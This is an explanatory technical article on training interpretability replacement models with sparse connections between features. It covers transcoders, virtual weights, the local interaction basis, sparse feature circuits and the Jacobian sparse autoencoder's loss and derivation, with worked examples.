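# Training replacement models for sparse computation: penalties and constraints on the connections between features

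## Why sparse activations can leave dense connections

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. They often study a language model through a replacement model, a second, more readable network trained to reproduce the activations or outputs of part or all of the first. Most units of a replacement model are zero on any given piece of text, so researchers have only a few to explain at a time. But even a few active units can have many connections among them, and since 2024 several groups have tried to make the connections sparse too.

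### Neurons, superposition and learned dictionaries

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector of numbers for each token. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write what a layer does to that vector as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

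Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The nonlinear function's outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons. Attention and the MLP each add their results to the vector, so at any depth it is a running sum of what came before. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and speak of layers reading from it and writing to it.

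Studying such a network neuron by neuron would work if each neuron fired for only one feature, such as the colour red in an image classifier (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). In language models, many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Results from small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* suggest that this happens because a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, provided each concept is absent from most inputs. This is called superposition, and it causes interference because activity along one direction registers partly along the others.

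A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, give its encoder and decoder as

s = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec

where s is a vector much longer than x, φ is a nonlinear function and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each entry of s is a latent, and researchers call it a feature once they read it as standing for a concept. A latent's row of W_enc is the direction it detects, and its column of W_dec is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ while keeping s sparse. One way to get the sparsity is a penalty on the size of the latents. Another is TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. Li (2026),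 in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studies public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, which keep 16 of their 32,768 latents.

SAE latents seem easier to interpret than neurons. In automated interpretability tests, one language model writes an explanation of a unit from the texts that activate it most, and a scoring model then uses the explanation to predict where the unit activates. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that SAE latents score much better on these tests than neurons, even when the comparison uses only the most active neurons in a layer.

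A transcoder uses the same encoder and decoder equations as an SAE but has a different target. It takes the vector that enters an MLP layer and predicts the vector that comes out, so its loss is ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus a sparsity penalty. This lets it replace the layer, rather than only describe a vector as an SAE does. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda rated 50 random latents of each kind without knowing which kind they were rating, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's. In that small sample, the transcoder's latents were no harder to interpret than the SAE's.

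In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a_ℓ′ for ℓ′ ≤ ℓ, where a_ℓ′ contains the activations of the latents that read at layer ℓ′. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built such models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) because per-layer transcoders need a new latent at every layer to represent a concept that persists through the network. With their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

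A crosscoder is a dictionary with one set of latents for several layers at once. Its encoder computes the latents f by adding up contributions from the activations at all those layers, f = ReLU(Σ W_enc(ℓ) a(ℓ) + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A separate decoder for each layer then reconstructs that layer's activations from f. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) motivates the design with a hypothetical case in which two features combine into a third and all three persist. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents to describe this case, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. The paper treats SAEs and transcoders as special cases of the crosscoder, and cross-layer transcoders as the variant whose latents read from one layer and predict the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

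### Counting latents and counting connections

Farnik and colleagues put one TopK SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, each with k = 32. Only 64 latents are active on any token, but each of the 32 active output latents can depend on each of the 32 active input latents, so up to 32 × 32 = 1,024 connections may matter on that token.

Activation sparsity means that few latents are active on a given token, in this case 64 across the two sides. How many of the 1,024 connections between them have any effect depends on computational sparsity, which is high when each latent depends on, and affects, few others. Farnik and colleagues measure computational sparsity with the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives that gives how much each output latent changes when each input latent changes slightly. With around 32,000 latents on each side, the table has about a billion entries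 per token. All but 1,024 of them are zero because at least one of the two latents is off. Nothing in ordinary SAE training pushes the remaining 1,024 towards zero.

Training SAEs separately can even add connections. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCALAR* that one SAE may represent a concept with a single latent while the next splits it into several narrower latents, omits it, or folds part of it into a correlated latent. The single upstream latent then needs links to every latent that represents part of the concept. These links are artefacts of how the two SAEs happened to divide the same information, and they make a circuit larger than the computation it describes.

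The figure of 1,024 also covers only latents that are already active, and a change upstream can switch others on. Li set one active latent to zero in each of five public pairs of TopK SAEs, with the second SAE one layer after the first. The set of active latents in the second SAE changed in 74 to 89 percent of cases. A latent just below the cutoff has an activation of exactly zero, and a small change upstream can raise it to roughly the cutoff value. Derivatives taken only among the latents that were active beforehand do not capture this jump.

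### Virtual weights

Two SAEs on either side of an MLP have the MLP's nonlinearity between them, so the strength of a connection between their latents depends on the text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda give the example of an input-side latent for Polish surnames that drives an output-side latent on one sentence. That sentence is not enough to tell whether English surnames would also drive the output-side latent, or whether the Polish surname latent sometimes fires without affecting it. Transcoders avoid this problem for direct connections, because their latents replace the MLP's nonlinear step and the residual stream between two transcoders involves only addition.

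The derivation is short. When upstream latent j has activation z_j, it adds z_j d_j to the residual stream, where d_j is its decoder vector. Downstream latent i takes the dot product of its encoder vector e_i with the stream. Since the stream is a sum, latent j's share of that product is z_j (e_i · d_j). Only z_j varies with the text. The other factor is fixed once training ends, and it is called the virtual weight. For all pairs of latents at once,

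V = W_enc(downstream) W_dec(upstream)

In a cross-layer transcoder, the upstream term is the sum of the latent's decoder vectors at the layers in between. V covers only the direct route through the residual stream. Attention can also carry a latent's output from one token to another, and the strength of that route does change with the text.

Hardly any of V's entries are zero. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, upstream latent A writes in the direction (1, 0), and downstream latent B reads in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The virtual weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, so when A has activation 2, B's input rises by 1.2, even if the two concepts are unrelated. The weight would be zero only if B read at a right angle to A, along (0, 1). Two dimensions allow only two mutually perpendicular directions, so any third concept has to overlap with at least one of the others.

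The same applies to real models, with larger numbers. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, argue that once the features at two layers are in superposition, the weights between them are as well. They use the term "interference weights" for the unwanted part, the connections that either don't help the network's performance or harm it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found clear cases in a trained one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and a 4,096-latent transcoder. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the model's prediction of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The size of a weight is therefore not enough to identify the real connections.

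### The long tail of weak connections

In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Drori (2025) observes that a latent in a standard dictionary is typically slightly sensitive to a long tail of upstream latents, and that these weak connections can sum to a large effect, so ignoring them isn't safe. He compares interpreting such a latent to reading a Python function with ten thousand inputs instead of ten.

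The tail of small contributions to a latent can together outweigh the few large ones. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active latents per token, so a prompt of 20 tokens has about 2,000. If five of them each contribute 1.0 to a downstream latent and the other 1,995 each contribute 0.01, the five large contributions total 5. The small ones total about 20 if they share a sign, but typically only about 0.45 if their signs are random, because they mostly cancel. Which case holds depends on the latent and the text, so it isn't safe to discard the tail without measuring it. The same 2,000 latents also form about two million pairs, which is consistent with the paper's report that graphs can reach millions of edges even for short prompts. Pruning reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and loses around 20 percent of the behaviour explained, but a pruned graph often still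 has tens of thousands of edges.

Turner and colleagues measured the tail more directly. They wrote out every virtual weight of their model, which turned its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. They then deleted weights, starting with those that affected the model's output least. Deleting 70 percent raised the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, by about 0.01 nats, and deleting 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. Keeping only 1 percent, about as many weights as the original model had parameters, badly damaged performance.

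Turner and colleagues also sampled 7,765 weights and estimated how much each one improves prediction. About 2.4 percent of all weights would account for 90 percent of the total improvement, but accounting for 99 percent would take 13.6 percent, or about 45 million weights in a one-layer model. These estimates treat each weight separately and ignore the combined effect of removing many at once. They also apply to only one choice of latents, and Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice would need fewer weights. Still, deleting weights after training did not give them a sparse model, which is a reason to encourage sparse connections during training, for instance with a penalty on the Jacobian or a learned mask over the virtual weights.

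### How to judge a sparser circuit

A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them that someone claims carries out a particular behaviour. The standard way to test the claim is ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with zero (zero ablation) or with its average over a dataset (mean ablation). Ablating everything outside the circuit tests sufficiency, or how much of the behaviour survives. Ablating only the circuit tests necessity, or how much of the behaviour is lost. A circuit can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, if two mechanisms produce the same answer in parallel, removing either may change nothing, so Ameisen and colleagues regard necessity as a somewhat restrictive standard.

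Two further measures concern the replacement model as a whole. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the target:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. Zero is perfect, and always guessing the average gives one. Li measured 0.125 and 0.148 for the public Pythia-70M SAEs at layers 3 and 4, so even ordinary dictionaries miss an eighth or more of the variance before anyone asks for sparse connections.

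FVU weighs all errors alike, whether or not they affect what the model predicts. Loss recovered looks at the predictions. It takes the original model's loss as the best case and, in one common version, the loss after mean ablation of the replaced part as the worst:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_replaced) / (L_ablated − L_original)

If the original loss is 3.0, the ablated loss is 4.0 and the loss with the replacement is 3.1, the replacement recovers 90 percent of the loss increase caused by ablation. This percentage depends heavily on the ablated loss. Almost any replacement looks good if ablation severely damages the model, but a tiny absolute error can look like a large failure when ablation barely raises the loss.

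None of these measures establishes faithfulness, the degree to which a replacement reaches its outputs by the same computation as the original network. Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing a latent's activation and comparing the effects in the original model with those in the replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

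They also describe a case where a simpler graph may be less faithful. On a prompt about capitals and countries, per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into latents at layer 1. The shorter version is far easier to read. But Copenhagen and Denmark latents also appeared to reinforce each other from layer to layer, and the cross-layer graph cannot show this. If the original model works that way too, the cross-layer graph is simpler because it leaves out part of the mechanism.

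Methods that sparsify connections face the same danger, because a training objective that rewards few connections can also reward a different computation that needs fewer. The first question is therefore whether sparse connections give simpler circuits that still describe the original model. The second is how much the sparsity increases reconstruction error, worsens predictions and adds to the compute needed for training.

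## Early work on interactions between features (2024)

SAEs assume superposition, so they give a layer many more latents than it has dimensions. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler possibility, that a layer has no more features than dimensions and its features look mixed together only because they don't line up with the neurons. If so, a change of coordinates would separate them without a dictionary. The right coordinates might also leave fewer connections between layers.

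### Choosing coordinates by what the next layer uses

The local interaction basis (LIB) is a new set of axes for the activations of each layer. The method starts at the last layer of interest, where it uses only principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. It then works backwards through the earlier layers. At each one, it subtracts the average activation, rotates the axes onto the principal components, drops those with almost no variance, and rescales each of the rest to have variance 1.

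The next step uses the Jacobian J, which here contains the derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to the rescaled directions in this layer. The method computes

M = average over the data of JᵀJ

For a direction v of length 1, vᵀMv is the average squared response of the next layer to a small step along v. The eigenvectors of M become the new axes, and their eigenvalues measure how much the next layer responds to each. The method drops axes with eigenvalues near zero and multiplies the others by the square root of the eigenvalue, so that a feature's scale reflects its effect downstream. Leaving out the dropped directions, the whole transformation is

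f̂ = Λ^½ V D^−½ U (f − f̄)

where U and D contain the directions and variances from PCA, and V and Λ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of M.

Suppose a layer holds two uncorrelated numbers a and b, each with variance 1, and the next layer computes only a + b. PCA keeps two directions because both vary. The Jacobian is (1, 1), so M is the 2×2 matrix of ones, with eigenvalue 2 along a + b and eigenvalue 0 along a − b. LIB keeps the sum and drops the difference, leaving one connection instead of two. In a real network, the Jacobian changes from input to input. Bushnaq and colleagues say that this kind of basis always gives the sparsest interactions for a single input, but they only conjecture that it does so for a whole dataset.

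They measure the interaction between feature j and feature i in the next layer with integrated gradients:

A_ij = f_j ∫₀¹ ∂F_i/∂z_j dα, evaluated at z = αf

F is the function that computes the next layer's features from this layer's. As α goes from 0 to 1, the layer's activations grow from zero to their actual values, and the integral averages the gradient over that range. The researchers then take the root mean square of A_ij over the dataset, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.

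These averages are the edges of an interaction graph. To find out how many edges matter, Bushnaq and colleagues delete them, starting with the smallest, until the network's accuracy or loss leaves a chosen range. Deleting an edge means setting the upstream feature to zero for one downstream feature while all the others still receive it.

### From toy networks to GPT2-small

The easiest test was a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Such networks typically represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, which makes their features easy to label. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five of them from different random starts and compared LIB with PCA. Across the five networks, 14 PCA features between attention and the MLP appeared to have no effect on later layers, compared with three LIB features. LIB kept 99.9 percent accuracy with fewer edges than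 PCA across attention in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three. In four of the five networks, PCA found at least as many features dominated by a single frequency as LIB did, so LIB's features were not clearly purer.

LIB did better on small image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. It needed fewer edges than PCA at every layer of all five networks, and 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. It also captured the distinction between animals and vehicles in a single direction at each layer, while PCA spread it over several. Setting that direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 percent, which is good evidence that the network uses it to tell animals from vehicles. But these networks have only 60 neurons per hidden layer and are only somewhat more accurate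 than logistic regression on the raw pixels.

Most of the advantage disappeared on GPT2-small, a 12-layer language model. The first four LIB directions tracked a token's position in the text, and a random sample of the other LIB directions was no easier to interpret than PCA directions. One direction in the sample responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained its moderate activations.

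With either basis, the researchers could delete 80 to 95 percent of the edges before the loss rose by 0.1, which they acknowledge is a relatively large increase. LIB allowed slightly more deletions, though the results were noisy. A layer with 768 features on each side has about 590,000 possible connections, so deleting 95 percent would still leave about 29,000 to read.

LIB consistently beat PCA in the attention and MLP layers of TinyStories-1M, a language model much smaller than GPT2-small. This may be because of the model's size or because the researchers could use a larger dataset. On GPT2-small, the Jacobian step covered only 512,000 tokens and took around 24 GPU-hours. They did not try more data because even a gain similar to that on TinyStories-1M would have left the GPT2-small graph too dense for their purposes.

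Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, contrary to their starting assumption. If so, no change of coordinates can separate all the features, and a sparse graph needs a wider dictionary. The result doesn't prove this, because the unproven choice of axes could also explain it.

### Finding connections after training

The usual approach in 2024 was to train wide dictionaries for activation sparsity alone and look for the important connections afterwards. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They wrote each activation vector as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term for whatever the SAE misses, so the sum equals the original vector exactly and the model's output stays the same. The latents and error terms are the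 nodes in a graph of the original model's computation.

To rank the nodes, the researchers choose a number m that captures the behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, they compare "The teacher" with "The teachers" and let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in m when that node alone takes the value it has on the other sentence. Running the model once for every latent would take too long, so they estimate the effect with a gradient:

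effect of a ≈ (∂m/∂a)(a_other − a)

This estimate needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the nodes together. It is too low in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues use a slower version that combines gradients from ten points between the two values. The effect of an edge from node u to node d has a similar form:

effect of u → d ≈ (∂m/∂d)(∂d/∂u)(u_other − u)

They then keep the nodes and edges whose effects exceed two chosen thresholds.

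Fewer than 100 nodes were enough to preserve most of the model's performance on agreement when all other nodes were set to their average values. Circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to preserve half. Marks and colleagues point out that the comparison is somewhat unfair to neurons, because a single error node carries a whole vector of leftover activity. Ablating the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged the model. Marks and colleagues also use "neurons" to mean single coordinates of activation vectors, which need not follow a nonlinear function. Neurons may still give sparse circuits, as the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) claims.

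Marks and colleagues did find a practical use for the circuits. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They then examined the 67 latents in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to the task and set those to zero. On biographies with a balanced mix of men and women, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, while accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to chance. The method required a short list of readable latents but not sparse connections among them.

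### The fixed part of a connection

The edges in a sparse feature circuit describe only the inputs used to compute them. But in a direct connection between transcoders, the virtual weight is fixed and only the upstream latent's activation depends on the input.

Part of this split carries over to attention. An attention head copies information from a source token s to a later token t. If x_s is the residual stream at the source and e_i is the encoder vector of a latent at the destination, the head's contribution to that latent is

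score(t, s) × (W_OVᵀ e_i) · x_s

where W_OV is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. The vector W_OVᵀ e_i is therefore fixed too, and it works like an encoder vector that reads from another token. The score, which sets how much attention t pays to s, depends on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues take the scores from the original model and do not try to explain them.

They also multiply a latent's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to see which tokens drive the latent directly. These fixed quantities let them study a latent without reading any text. In one case, they traced a latent in GPT2-small back to earlier latents for semicolons, years, surnames and opening brackets. They guessed that it fires on semicolons in academic citations, and confirmed this by checking the texts that activate it most.

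They still prune to build a circuit for a particular prompt. Their algorithm starts from one latent and keeps the k earlier latents and attention heads that contribute most to it. It then repeats the search from each of these, keeping only the k strongest paths after every step.

### What pruning can and cannot deliver

Once the dictionaries are trained, pruning takes little compute and leaves their reconstruction error unchanged. If a behaviour runs through a few strong connections, pruning has a good chance of finding them. But it can only select from the connections between existing latents, and it cannot merge latents that split a single concept.

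A circuit small enough to read may leave out most of the behaviour. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the node threshold until 86 nodes remained, few enough to label by hand. The resulting circuit is understandable, with some latents detecting whether the subject is singular or plural and others carrying that information past the end of the clause. But it preserved only 21 percent of the model's performance.

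Their sufficiency test also ablates nodes rather than edges. The nodes in the circuit can still affect one another through every connection in the model, including those below the edge threshold, so a good score does not show that the edges in the diagram are sufficient. Bushnaq and colleagues test sparse connections more directly by deleting edges.

When an algorithm prunes contributions step by step, the losses compound. For example, if all contributions are positive and the ones it keeps supply 60 percent of the input at each of three steps, the remaining paths account for at most 0.6³, or about 22 percent, of the input to the final latent.

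The ranking can also be wrong. Dunefsky and colleagues studied prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT2-small should complete with a later year. They replaced one MLP with a transcoder, kept the k latents whose activations varied most and set the others to zero. With fewer than 24 latents, this worked better than keeping the same number of MLP neurons. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th latent, apparently because it raised the probability of all years about equally. Ranking connections by virtual weight has a similar weakness, since some large weights are interference.

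Even an accurate circuit describes only the behaviour that the researchers chose to study. Another behaviour may depend on different edges of the same dense graph, so combining many small circuits does not give a sparse description of the whole model.

### A proposal to penalise connections

*Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models* (Dunefsky, 2024) presented the transcoder work on the AI Alignment Forum in April. In the discussion, a reader asked about training transcoders at several layers in parallel, with a penalty to make the connections between them sparse as well as their activations. Dunefsky replied that he had tried something similar and that it hadn't quite worked.

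His version was smaller than the proposal. He took an SAE for the output of an MLP and trained a transcoder for the same MLP, and added a penalty on the virtual weights from the transcoder's latents to the SAE's to the usual transcoder loss:

λ‖W_enc(SAE) W_dec(TC)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Many of the resulting latents were polysemantic, and the connections looked strange. Dunefsky put the idea aside, though he thought a few adjustments might make it work.

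He did not identify the cause, but geometry is one likely obstacle. In 768 dimensions, a decoder vector can be perpendicular to at most 767 encoder vectors, unless the encoder vectors are arranged in a special way. If the SAE has 20,000 latents, each transcoder latent keeps more than 19,000 connections that the penalty can shrink but not remove. The penalty also treats every pair of latents alike, including pairs that are never active on the same token. Farnik and colleagues later penalised the Jacobian instead, which involves only latents that are active together, and *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* introduced a learned mask over the virtual weights.

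## How Jacobian sparse autoencoders are trained (February 2025)

A Jacobian sparse autoencoder (JSAE) is a pair of TopK SAEs, one for the input of an MLP layer and one for its output. Researchers train the two together, with a penalty on the connections between their latents. Farnik and colleagues introduced the method in February 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. It works on ordinary text, so researchers don't have to choose in advance which behaviour to study.

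JSAE training keeps the language model's weights fixed and looks for latents that describe the model's computation with fewer strong connections. A commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, a post announcing the work, thought that the method made the autoencoders' computation sparse rather than the language model's, and asked why the researchers did not simply prune the model's weights. Pruning would change the computation that the researchers want to explain. The local interaction basis had a similar aim, but it could have no more features than the layer had dimensions.

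### The function and the loss

The method treats the MLP as a function from one list of latents to another:

f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ d_x ∘ τ_k

The steps run from right to left. First, τ_k applies the TopK rule to the input latents. The input SAE's decoder d_x turns these latents into a dense vector x̂, and the model's MLP f computes an output from x̂. The output SAE's encoder e_y turns that output into latents, ending with its own TopK step. The input latents already have at most k nonzero entries, so τ_k leaves them unchanged and affects only the derivatives.

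The Jacobian of f_s has an entry J_ij = ∂s_y,i/∂s_x,j for each output latent i and input latent j. The loss that Farnik and colleagues minimise is, for one token,

L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ_i Σ_j |J_ij|

The first two terms are the mean squared reconstruction errors of the two SAEs. The third is an L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries. At most k² entries are nonzero, so dividing by k² gives the average strength of a connection between active latents. The coefficient λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and weaker connections, and with λ = 0 the two train independently as ordinary SAEs. The loss needs no penalty on the latents because TopK already limits how many are active.

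An L1 penalty falls by the same amount whether a given reduction is made to a large entry or a small one. Reducing an entry from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers the sum of absolute values by 0.1, and so does reducing an entry from 0.1 to 0. If the penalty used squares instead, the first change would lower the sum of squares by 0.39 and the second by only 0.01, so training would mostly shrink the large connections and leave the many weak ones in place.

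L1 also keeps shrinking the large entries, which may be the connections that matter. *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* reports experiments with about a dozen other penalties. Of these, SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation) seemed to give a slightly better trade-off. It acts like L1 on small entries but stops shrinking entries above a certain size. The paper uses L1 for simplicity.

The L1 penalty does not make the connections between active latents exactly zero. Each Jacobian entry sums contributions from all the MLP's neurons, and these would have to cancel perfectly for the entry to be zero. Farnik and colleagues therefore count the entries above a small threshold, such as 0.01. Later methods get exact zeros by masking connections.

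The SAEs could also lower the penalty without making the connections sparser, by rescaling their latents. If every input latent's activation doubled and its decoder vector halved, the reconstruction would stay the same, but every entry of J would halve because each unit of activation would contribute half as much to x̂. Farnik and colleagues prevent this by rescaling every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step. This also prevents the opposite change in the output SAE, where the latents would shrink and the decoder vectors would grow to compensate.

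### A trillion derivatives per batch

For a typical set-up, Farnik and colleagues assume about 1,000 tokens per batch and about 32,000 latents in each SAE. The 32,000 comes from a model dimension of about 1,000 and an expansion factor of 32, meaning 32 latents per dimension. The full Jacobian for one batch would then have

1,000 × 32,000 × 32,000 ≈ 10¹² entries

At four bytes per entry, it would take about four terabytes of memory at every training step.

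TopK makes almost all of these entries zero. An output latent well below the cutoff stays at zero when the input changes slightly, so its row of J is zero. The columns for inactive input latents are also zero, because f_s begins by applying τ_k, which removes any small positive value added to an inactive latent. Without τ_k, that value would usually change the MLP's output and the derivative would not be zero, even though the input SAE could never produce such a vector, because it would have more than k active latents.

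This leaves a k × k table for each token, so with k = 32 the whole batch has about a million entries instead of a trillion.

TopK also keeps the table the same size on every token. In a ReLU SAE, the number of active latents varies, so one token might have 20 on each side and 400 connections, while another has 60 on each side and 3,600. *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* explains that tables of different sizes are harder to store together, and that researchers would have to decide how to distribute the penalty across tokens. Adding up all the entries would give the second token nine times as many terms as the first. However, Farnik and colleagues consider relying on TopK a limitation, because it can encourage latents that are active on a large share of tokens.

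### Deriving the Jacobian

Training software normally obtains derivatives by automatic differentiation, which works backwards from one output at a time. Filling the k × k table this way would take k backward passes. Farnik and colleagues instead derive a formula for the type of MLP in GPT-2 and Pythia:

z = W_1 x̂ + b_1

y = W_2 φ(z) + b_2

Here z has one entry for each neuron in the MLP, and φ is the activation function. Pythia uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

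The formula comes from following a small change δ in input latent j through each step:

1. The decoder changes x̂ by δ times column j of W_x^dec.
2. W_1 turns this into a change in the input of each neuron.
3. Neuron ℓ responds in proportion to its current slope, φ′(z_ℓ).
4. W_2 combines the neurons' responses into a change in the MLP's output y.
5. Row i of W_y^enc turns the change in y into a change in output latent i.

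The biases are constant, so they drop out. Multiplying the factors and summing over the neurons gives

J_ij = Σ_ℓ (W_y^enc W_2)_iℓ φ′(z_ℓ) (W_1 W_x^dec)_ℓj

when latents i and j are both active, and zero otherwise. With only the active rows of W_y^enc and the active columns of W_x^dec, the whole table is

J = W_y^enc(active) W_2 · diag(φ′(z)) · W_1 W_x^dec(active)

The product on the right describes how strongly each active input latent drives each neuron. The diagonal matrix multiplies each neuron's row by that neuron's slope, and the product on the left describes how strongly each neuron affects each active output latent. The calculation needs three matrix multiplications, one each for the left and right products and one to combine them.

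The penalty is now a function of the SAEs' weights, so the training software can differentiate it along with the rest of the loss. Its gradients act directly on the input SAE's decoder and the output SAE's encoder. The formula also includes W_1 and W_2, but these are the language model's weights, which stay fixed.

### A worked example

Suppose k = 2 and the MLP has two ReLU neurons, with

W_y^enc W_2 = [[1, 0], [0.5, 1]]

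W_1 W_x^dec = [[2, 0.1], [0, 1]]

In the first matrix, each row is an output latent and each column is a neuron. Neuron 1 affects output latent 1 with strength 1 and output latent 2 with strength 0.5, while neuron 2 affects only output latent 2. In the second matrix, each row is a neuron and each column is an input latent. Input latent 1 drives only neuron 1. Input latent 2 mainly drives neuron 2, but also slightly drives neuron 1.

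A ReLU neuron has slope 1 when it is on and slope 0 when it is off. If both neurons are on, the diagonal matrix changes nothing and

J = [[2, 0.1], [1, 1.05]]

The last entry adds the contributions of two routes from input latent 2 to output latent 2. The route through neuron 1 contributes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the route through neuron 2 contributes 1 × 1 = 1. The penalty is λ times the mean absolute entry, which is (2 + 0.1 + 1 + 1.05)/4 = 1.0375.

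If neuron 2 is off on another token, its route disappears:

J = [[2, 0.1], [1, 0.05]]

The mean is now (2 + 0.1 + 1 + 0.05)/4 = 0.7875. The weights have not changed, but the connection between input latent 2 and output latent 2 has dropped from 1.05 to 0.05. A pair of latents in a JSAE therefore has no single connection strength, so researchers need to examine J on many tokens to describe how the pair behaves.

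Training can lower the penalty by changing the directions of the dictionary vectors. For example, it could change the output SAE's encoder so that neuron 1 no longer affects output latent 2. If everything else stayed the same and both neurons were on, J would become [[2, 0.1], [0, 1]], with a mean of 0.775. If the input SAE's decoder also changed so that input latent 2 no longer drove neuron 1, J would become [[2, 0], [0, 1]], with only two connections and a mean of 0.75. Such changes usually worsen reconstruction, so training favours them only when the reduction in the penalty outweighs the extra error.

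The example also shows a weakness of derivatives, which is that they describe only the effects of small changes. When neuron 2 is off, the derivative is 0.05, but a larger increase in input latent 2 could switch the neuron on, and output latent 2 would then respond with strength 1.05. Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse computation guarantees a sparse Jacobian, but the reverse is not always true. They tested separately how well the derivatives predict the effects of larger changes.

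### Why the MLP receives the true input

Farnik and colleagues first tried training the whole system as a single chain, as the definition of f_s suggests. The MLP received the reconstruction x̂, and the output SAE was trained to reconstruct f(x̂). Training was unstable because the output SAE's training data changed whenever the input SAE did. Early on, the input SAE produced meaningless reconstructions, so the output SAE had nothing useful to learn from. The output SAE then made the input SAE less stable through the Jacobian penalty.

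They solved the problem by giving the MLP the true input x:

s_x = e_x(x), x̂ = d_x(s_x)

y = f(x), s_y = e_y(y), ŷ = d_y(s_y)

Both SAEs now learn from data that stay the same throughout training, and only the penalty links them. Farnik and colleagues also consider this version more faithful to the language model, because the data are activations that really pass through the MLP.

But the output SAE learns from f(x), while f_s, the function that the Jacobian is supposed to describe, starts from the input latents and can only compute f(x̂). f(x̂) matches f(x) only to the extent that the input SAE reconstructs x well. No term in the loss compares f_s(s_x) with s_y, so f_s(s_x) could be a poor approximation of s_y even if both SAEs reconstruct well.

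The slopes can also differ, because the derivation evaluates φ′ at the reconstructed input x̂, while the MLP runs on the true input x during training. If a ReLU neuron receives 0.05 from x and −0.05 from x̂, it is on for x and off for x̂. In the worked example, such a difference in neuron 2 would change the mean entry of J from 1.0375 to 0.7875. Pythia uses GELU, whose slope changes gradually, so small reconstruction errors should matter less there.

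### Training settings and time

Farnik and colleagues trained each pair on 300 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text dataset, excluding its collection of copyrighted books. They set k to 32 and used an expansion factor of 32 or 64. They set λ to 1 by default and to 0.5 for Pythia-410m. They raised λ gradually to its full value over the first 5 percent of training, which gave the SAEs some time to learn to reconstruct before the full penalty applied. Each decoder started as the transpose of its encoder, so every latent initially wrote in the direction that it read.

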